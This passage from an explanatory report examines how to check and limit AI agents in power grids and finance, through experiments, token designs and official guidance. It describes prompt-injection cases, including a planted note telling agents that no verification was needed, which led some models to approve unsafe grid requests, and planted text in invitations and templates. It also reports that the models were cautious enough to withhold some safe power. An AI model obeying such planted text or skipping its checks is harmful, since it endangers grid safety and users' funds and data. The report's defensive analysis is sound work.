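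The benefit depended on letting the meter readings override the other data. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator along with the false solar data, they moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back towards the true value. With both methods set to reject about the same number of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe ones and the direct comparison approved 8%. Attacks tailored to each method succeeded more often, getting 20% of unsafe requests past the full independent check and 78% past the estimator.

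Asking the solar installations for fresh readings barely helped, because the attacker falsified those too. When the software only tested the new readings for consistency, 94% of unsafe requests still got through.

Wrong switch records, the fault in the example with four lines, were comparatively easy to detect. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the basic power-flow check approved 44% of unsafe requests, while the test for inconsistent data stopped all of them. But that test also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record, so a grid that relies on it needs staff who can find the error quickly.

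Smaller record errors were harder to catch. Electricity on this grid travels on three sets of conductors, called phases, and some records assigned a solar installation to the wrong phase. In these cases, the check with the inconsistency test approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the independent meters and trial reduced that to 12%. The meters helped less here because the operator used the same faulty records to determine each meter's phase.

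### Would an agent check without being forced to?

Xia also had three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide whether to approve the requests. The models could use the state estimator, predict the effect of a change, read the smart meters and run a small trial. During attacks, a simple script that trusted the estimator approved every unsafe request.

The models did much better. They usually read the smart meters without being told to, and none of the 174 unsafe requests under attack led to excessive voltage. But their caution also meant that when the data was accurate, they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release, compared with 96% for the script combined with the independent check.

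The models checked less reliably when the request came with a planted note saying that no verification was required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to excessive voltage in four of 23 unsafe cases for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus.

Applying the independent check to the models' decisions prevented seven of these eight violations and caused no new ones. In a later test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the same check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests it had wrongly approved.

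That result is a reason to improve the check, but not to let the agent decide whether to use it. The attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the agents' habits, though real attackers could. The tests also covered only one company's models, with 50 cases per condition, and were reported in a single-author preprint.

Checking can disturb the grid because the agents' small trials are physical actions. In seven of 1,027 cases, the trials pushed the voltage slightly over the limit, so they need limits of their own.

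### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, establish rules and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary.

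CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, because a problem may grow before operators notice it.

Several recommendations would change how information and commands pass between systems:

- The control network should send data out to the AI system, without giving that system permanent access back in.
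- Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or voltage readings.
- Operators should set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from people and other machines.

The first of these has the largest effect on agents. An agent that only receives exported data can recommend opening a breaker but can't open it, so a prompt injection can't directly become a command. Letting the agent act requires building a separate route for its commands, which gives the operator one place to put a power-flow check.

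Separate logging would address the problem in the ServiceNow test, where an agent's actions probably appeared under an administrator's name. The advice on other sensors matches Xia's results, but under the guidance each operator must decide which readings are independent enough.

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, which would make returning to manual control harder. It also warns that false alarms can distract operators, and an AI system added to catch more faults may produce more false alarms. CISA therefore recommends regular training and tests away from live equipment. It notes that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business systems, so a plant can't simply buy a product certified for this use.

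None of the guidance's four principles specifically covers tasks passed between agents. An operator following the guidance would still need to decide how old a line status can be before a planning agent must refuse it, and who may confirm a new one.

The guidance relies heavily on human judgement, and the 2003 blackout shows how that can fail. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off demand but didn't know they needed to. An operator who approves an agent's switching plan while looking at the same outdated line status would be no better informed than they were. The approval screen needs to show a reading that neither the monitoring agent nor the planning agent supplied, and the time of that reading.

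## Limiting authority at each handoff: technical proposals and official guidance

A fresh meter reading can show an operator that a switching plan is safe, but not whether the agent that sent the plan was authorized to send it. Software usually checks authorization with an access token, a piece of data that an agent attaches to each request to show what it is allowed to do.

### What an access token leaves out

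Many online services issue tokens under OAuth, a set of standards that lets people give a program access to an account without revealing their password. Each token carries permissions called scopes, such as "files.read". The service checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired and that its scopes cover the program's request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that an ordinary scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which task the access is for, which files the task needs, who may receive their contents or how often the agent may read them. The token also usually doesn't identify the person who started the task or the agents that passed it on. A request from a sub-agent can therefore look the same whether the sub-agent is working for the finance director or following an instruction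 in a stranger's email.

Only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems, according to a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite. Strata has a commercial interest in this problem, but the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, shows the same gap. Each call can be traced to the agent's role, but not to the person the agent is working for.

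### Narrowing a permission for a treasury report

Attenuation means narrowing a permission each time an agent passes it on. Suppose a bank's treasurer asks a treasury agent for the morning's cash report. The agent reads the balances of 40 accounts, adds them up by currency and writes the text. It then asks a chart agent to draw the charts, a task that requires only the totals.

| Request | Permission attached | Result | What the signature proves |
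|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05: treasury agent reads the balances | Read 40 balances and their totals and save one report, for task 812, until 10:00 | Accepted | The bank's permission server issued this permission |
| 9:12: chart agent reads the totals | The same permission, restricted to reading totals until 9:20 | Accepted | The permission came from that server, and nobody has removed a restriction |
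| 9:14: chart agent requests a payment of £250,000 | The same as at 9:12 | Refused | The permission is genuine, but it doesn't cover payments |

The chart agent might have requested the payment because of text planted in a chart template. The payment system doesn't need to detect that text, because it only compares the request with the permission.

The chart agent could also ask the treasury agent to make the payment. That request would fail too, because the treasury agent has no permission to pay anyone for task 812. But if the treasury agent held a general token for paying suppliers, it might use that token and become a confused deputy. The orchestrator's permissions therefore have to be as specific to the task as the sub-agent's.

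Surapani and colleagues describe a stricter approach, called object capabilities, in which a program has no general permissions and can use only those it receives with a task. They found no agent framework that enforces this all the way from the user to the final tool.

Restricting the chart agent to totals works only if the bank's software can supply them separately from balances. If it can't, the treasury agent can send the totals to the chart agent, which then needs no access to the bank's systems.

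Even totals can reveal more than intended. If the euro total falls from €80 million to €65 million between two reports, the chart agent can infer that about €15 million left the bank's accounts. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that fully limits what an agent can learn by combining information it is allowed to see.

### Two ways to make a narrower token

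With OAuth token exchange, the treasury agent sends its token to the permission server and requests a weaker one for the chart agent. The server can refuse and has a record of the exchange. The new token can identify both the user and the agent acting for them. However, every handoff requires a call to the server.

Macaroons and Biscuits are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting the server. A macaroon does this with a keyed hash, *H*, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The server has a secret key *k* and a description of the permission, *m*, and it adds a first restriction, *c*₁, "task 812 only":

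- *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *m*)
- *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁)

The treasury agent receives *m*, *c*₁ and *s*₁. It adds its own restriction, *c*₂ ("totals only, until 9:20"), by computing *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂). It then sends *m*, both restrictions and *s*₂ to the chart agent, but withholds *s*₁.

The chart agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove *c*₂ because it would need *s*₁, which it never received and can't work out from *s*₂. The bank's system has *k*, so it can recompute the chain and compare the last code with the one attached to the request.

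Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without holding the secret key. They also express restrictions in a small logic language, which allows more complicated rules.

Either kind of token lets the treasury agent pass on its full permission unchanged. The cryptography prevents anyone from widening the permission but doesn't require the agent to narrow it. A basic macaroon also doesn't identify who added each restriction. Identifying each contributor requires a separate signature from each agent, as in the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which starts with the user's approval and adds a signed entry at each handoff.

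*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes Delegation Capability Tokens based on macaroons or Biscuits, two existing kinds of authorization token. In the paper's example, a token lets a sub-agent read one project folder in Google Drive and do nothing else. The researchers also suggest controlling which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at a job may not be good at judging other agents. They present the tokens as an illustration, not a finished product.

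Widely used software has only part of this. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues criticised the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, for giving callers all of a tool's functions or none. A July revision of MCP lets an agent start with a narrow permission and request a wider one when a tool refuses a call. But this covers only connections between agents and tools, not handoffs between agents.

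Surapani and colleagues rated three setups: MCP with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical chain of agents spanning two companies. All three got the lowest rating for narrowing permissions between agents, and the cross-company chain got it on all seven of the review's requirements. The reviewers chose the requirements themselves and based their ratings on documentation rather than tests of running systems.

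### A valid permission can carry a false statement

If the treasury agent counts one account twice, the chart agent will draw a misleading chart even though its permission is valid. The signature covers only the permission, so it doesn't show whether the totals are right.

It also can't prove that the treasurer wanted a particular result. According to Surapani and colleagues, a signature can show that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that a person understood and intended what an agent later did with it. They don't expect better cryptography to solve this, because a language model interprets the person's request before the agent acts.

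Their travel agent example shows how much can be lost in that step. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The orchestrator gives a booking sub-agent permission to spend up to $1,500, and the sub-agent finds a flight for $847. Software can check the destination, the date and whether the price is within the limit, but it can't check whether the flight is the cheapest without searching again. If the sub-agent missed a $600 flight, the payment would still go through.

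A language model could translate the request into rules, but planted text might cause it to write overly broad ones. Showing the user the rules before the task starts would help. Reading "one flight, Tokyo, Tuesday, at most $1,500" once takes less effort than approving each search and booking step, and any software that handles the payment can enforce that rule.

Companies also lack a common vocabulary for such rules. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests can carry details such as an amount or a recipient, but the sender and receiver must agree on what each field means. If one bank's "total" includes pending payments and another's doesn't, a token restricted to "totals" gives access to different information at each bank.

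### Withdrawing permission during a task

Suppose the treasurer cancels the report at 9:13. The chart agent's permission runs until 9:20, so a system that checks only the token will accept requests for another seven minutes, or 420 requests at one per second.

Tokens that last one minute would reduce this to at most 60, but an eight-hour task would then need 480 of them. Alternatively, the bank's system could look up task 812 before carrying out each request and refuse the request if the treasurer has cancelled the task. A cancellation would then take effect almost immediately, but every request would have to wait for the lookup, and all work would stop if the lookup service failed.

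The cancellation must also reach every agent. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unsupervised after the agent that started them has stopped. They also warn that an agent can commit a company to a purchase after losing the authority to make it, often because software checked that authority only at the start of the task. If every permission carries the number of the original task, cancelling that number can stop every agent in the chain.

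Tomašev and colleagues propose withdrawing authority automatically. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring flags suspicious behaviour, the system would invalidate the agent's tokens and those further down the chain. But they also list false complaints as a threat to reputation scores. With automatic withdrawal, someone could use such complaints to interrupt a competitor's work.

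One proposal for long chains is to set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the user for new authority. This would give the user someone to hold responsible, but the company that accepted liability might not have enough money to cover the losses.

Withdrawing permission can't undo a completed payment or erase data that an agent has already read. Reid and colleagues' controls therefore include cancellation windows, during which someone can reverse a commitment before it becomes binding. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion serves the same purpose. When two companies are involved, both have to agree to the delay, because neither can alone undo something that has reached the other.

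Most of these proposals are designs for products that don't yet exist in standard form. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw permission during a task, including from sub-agents and from requests already waiting to run.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are signed statements that authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. The bookkeeper in the opening example could sign a mandate that lets the paying agent send the printing firm up to £5,000 in total by Friday, to the bank account the company has on file.

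| What goes wrong | What happens with this mandate |
|---|---|
| The agent reads £4,200 as £42,000 | The payment is over the limit and fails |
| A forged invoice gives another account number | The account doesn't match and the payment fails |
| The agent pays the £4,200 invoice twice | The second payment takes the total over £5,000 and fails |
| The printer charges £4,900 for work worth £4,200 | The payment goes through |
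| The bookkeeper cancels the order but not the mandate | The payment goes through |

The protection depends on the mandate's exact terms, and looser terms would let more of these errors through. For example, if the limit applied to each payment instead of the total, the agent could pay the same invoice repeatedly.

Tomašev and colleagues value mandates for capping the loss and leaving evidence of who authorised the spending. But they point out that the protocol can't check whether the buyer received what they paid for. It also has no built-in way to hold money until delivery, release it in stages or recover it after a mistake. A buyer who wants these protections needs a separate arrangement.

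The independent test in *Whispers of Wealth* used planted text to manipulate a shopping agent during the steps before payment. A spending limit would cap the cost of a bad purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing the user's data.

### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues use a calendar assistant to show that what a check can catch depends on where it is placed. A user asks the assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary details and then email them.

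A check next to the orchestrator can refuse both steps. It has the original request, which covered only the calendar, and it can record that the idea of sending an email came from an invitation. But a sub-agent that reaches the email service by another route avoids this check.

Every email must pass a check at the email service before it leaves. But that check may be based only on a valid token and an outside address, in which case it must either block all outside email or let this message through. Using both checks covers more cases than either alone, if the token carries the limits of the original task to the email service.

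This example is constructed, so it shows how the checks should work but not how often they succeed. The order of the checks is useful, with software refusing anything outside the task before the user decides whether to make an exception.

### Asking a person, and what it costs

Out-of-band confirmation means getting the user's decision through a channel the agent can't influence, such as a banking app on the user's phone. The app should take the amount and recipient from the payment system, because an agent that writes the approval message can describe a payment to a thief as one to a printing company.

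Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the user the action, its target, the data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the original task. The user should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. This gives the user far more information than "Allow this action?" but takes longer to read.

An employee with 30 minutes a day for approvals can spend a minute on each of 30 requests. With 300 requests, they have six seconds for each, barely enough to compare two bank account numbers. People who receive too many requests tend to approve them mechanically or choose an option such as "remember my approval", which gives the agent a broad permission again. All three reports warn about this, but none measures how quickly reviewers stop paying attention.

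Automatic checks are usually much faster than human approval. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, checking 500 tool calls takes 10 seconds. Waiting 10 minutes for a manager to approve one step takes 60 times as long. The 20 milliseconds is an assumption, since Surapani and colleagues describe the delays from different checks only as low or moderate. Rafy's power-flow check took far less time, but a check in which another language model reads a document would take much more.

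For these reasons, Surapani and colleagues would require a person to approve actions with serious consequences: payments, deletions, external messages, changes to permissions and new software releases. The service would check medium-risk actions automatically, while simple requests to read data would need only a token with narrow permissions and a log entry.

Tomašev and colleagues also want the level of scrutiny to depend on the task, but worry that competition will weaken that scrutiny, because an agent that skips expensive checks can offer a lower price and a faster answer. They therefore propose compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions. They also warn against putting someone in the chain merely to take the blame, without enough information or control to change the outcome.

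### What six security agencies advised in May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain go further than either paper. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or eliminating it may be safer.

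In the guidance, the agencies use a hypothetical customer-service agent to show why they want a check on every request. The agent sorts support tickets and can look up accounts. Its owner adds an outside scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's permissions, and the system checks access only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the tool, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds.

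The guidance recommends several controls that would interrupt this sequence:

- a central system that checks identity and permission again for each request
- credentials that expire when the job is complete
- strict boundaries between agents with different functions, and controls on the handoffs between them
- an expiry time for every delegated permission, and a record of who granted it to whom
- checks that a message is unaltered and recent before anyone uses it

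The last of these covers a gap in ordinary permission checks, which can accept an old instruction because its signature is still valid. Similarly, an old line status can carry the correct sensor name. The agencies also advise confirming important facts in an agent's output against multiple sources, so their advice covers content as well as identity and authority.

A human should approve any action that is hard to reverse or has a high impact before an agent takes it, and system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need this approval. For moderate risks, the guidance suggests having several agents approve the action. As with any checker, this adds little unless those agents have a separate source of information.

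The agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. Their limit to non-sensitive tasks works better as advice on where to start than as a strict rule, which would exclude even the treasury report because a bank's balances are sensitive. The agencies also note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they set out further controls for organisations that have gone beyond that starting point, including approval procedures for high-stakes actions.

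### How financial supervisors differ

Financial supervisors mostly assume that firms will use agents and hold the firms responsible for the results. FINRA in the United States and ESMA in the EU both take this approach, and neither limits agents to low-risk tasks.

Britain has taken both approaches. Its National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, while the FCA has published examples of good and poor practice in using AI and received applications to test payments made by agents. A supervised trial with a small spending limit may satisfy both bodies' aims, but an agent that can pay anyone from a company's main account would conflict with the security advice.

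The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the financial sector, consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk that would also cover agents. In 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate framework for AI agents in all sectors. Surapani and colleagues report that, under this framework, agents' actions should be traceable and auditable.

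### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these include systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An agent that can shut down part of a grid to prevent damage could qualify, while one that drafts maintenance reports probably wouldn't.

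Surapani and colleagues stress that a system isn't high-risk just because it works in a listed field. The Act exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, for example, as long as they don't materially influence a decision. Whether an agent has that influence may be hard to judge when it is part of a chain. A monitoring agent that only summarises line statuses seems to do preparatory work, but a wrong summary can determine which breaker the planning agent proposes to open.

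Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, build in automatic event logs and give the organisations that use it enough information to interpret its output. People must be able to monitor the system, intervene and interrupt it. In a chain of agents, an effective stop button would have to halt the sub-agents as well as the orchestrator.

The Act doesn't require macaroons, token exchange or any other specific design, so a company could meet the logging duty in several ways. But separate logs from each agent will be of limited use if nobody can connect them.

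The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, these provisions do not require operators in the EU to log or interrupt their agents, though other security and safety laws still apply.

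| Rule or guidance | Status | What it means for a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Check every request and record who delegated it |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Keep agents' actions traceable |
| ESMA's trading briefing | Non-binding, though the EU trading rules behind it are binding | A firm is responsible for algorithms it gets from others |
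| US market access rule | Binding on brokers with market access | Apply limits to every order, whoever or whatever generated it |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties for high-risk critical infrastructure from December 2027 | Log events and let people interrupt the system |

The market access rule is the only entry in the table that already requires firms to have an automatic check between a program's decision and its effect, and it applies to one kind of action in one industry.

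### The case for faster adoption

Strict limits also have drawbacks. Surapani and colleagues argue that burdensome approval procedures lead employees to set up agents in secret, using their own access or shared keys. The company then has no list of these agents and can't narrow or withdraw their permissions. It would be safer to make the official route easier than the unofficial one, with quick registration and ready-made access tokens with narrow permissions.

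Waiting to adopt agents also doesn't keep a company from encountering them. According to Reid and colleagues, individuals can start using powerful agents without asking a risk department, and those agents are beginning to use companies' services. A company with no agents of its own will still need a way to check their requests.

The benefits can also be large, as Kim and colleagues found when they gave financial analysis to a team of agents with an orchestrator. Much of that work requires only read access, so a company can get the benefit without letting any agent move money.

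These arguments are strongest for work that someone can check and reverse, and weaker for payments and switching, where one error can cost more than months of saved labour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations widen an agent's access in stages and reduce it again after failures, but they don't say how much evidence should justify each step.

Before letting the treasury agent pay suppliers, the bank could have it propose payments while staff continue to make them. If 300 proposals in a row are correct, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would make 300 correct proposals in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct proposals in a row. Both figures hold only if future payments resemble the tested ones, so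 they don't cover an attacker who sends the agent a forged invoice.
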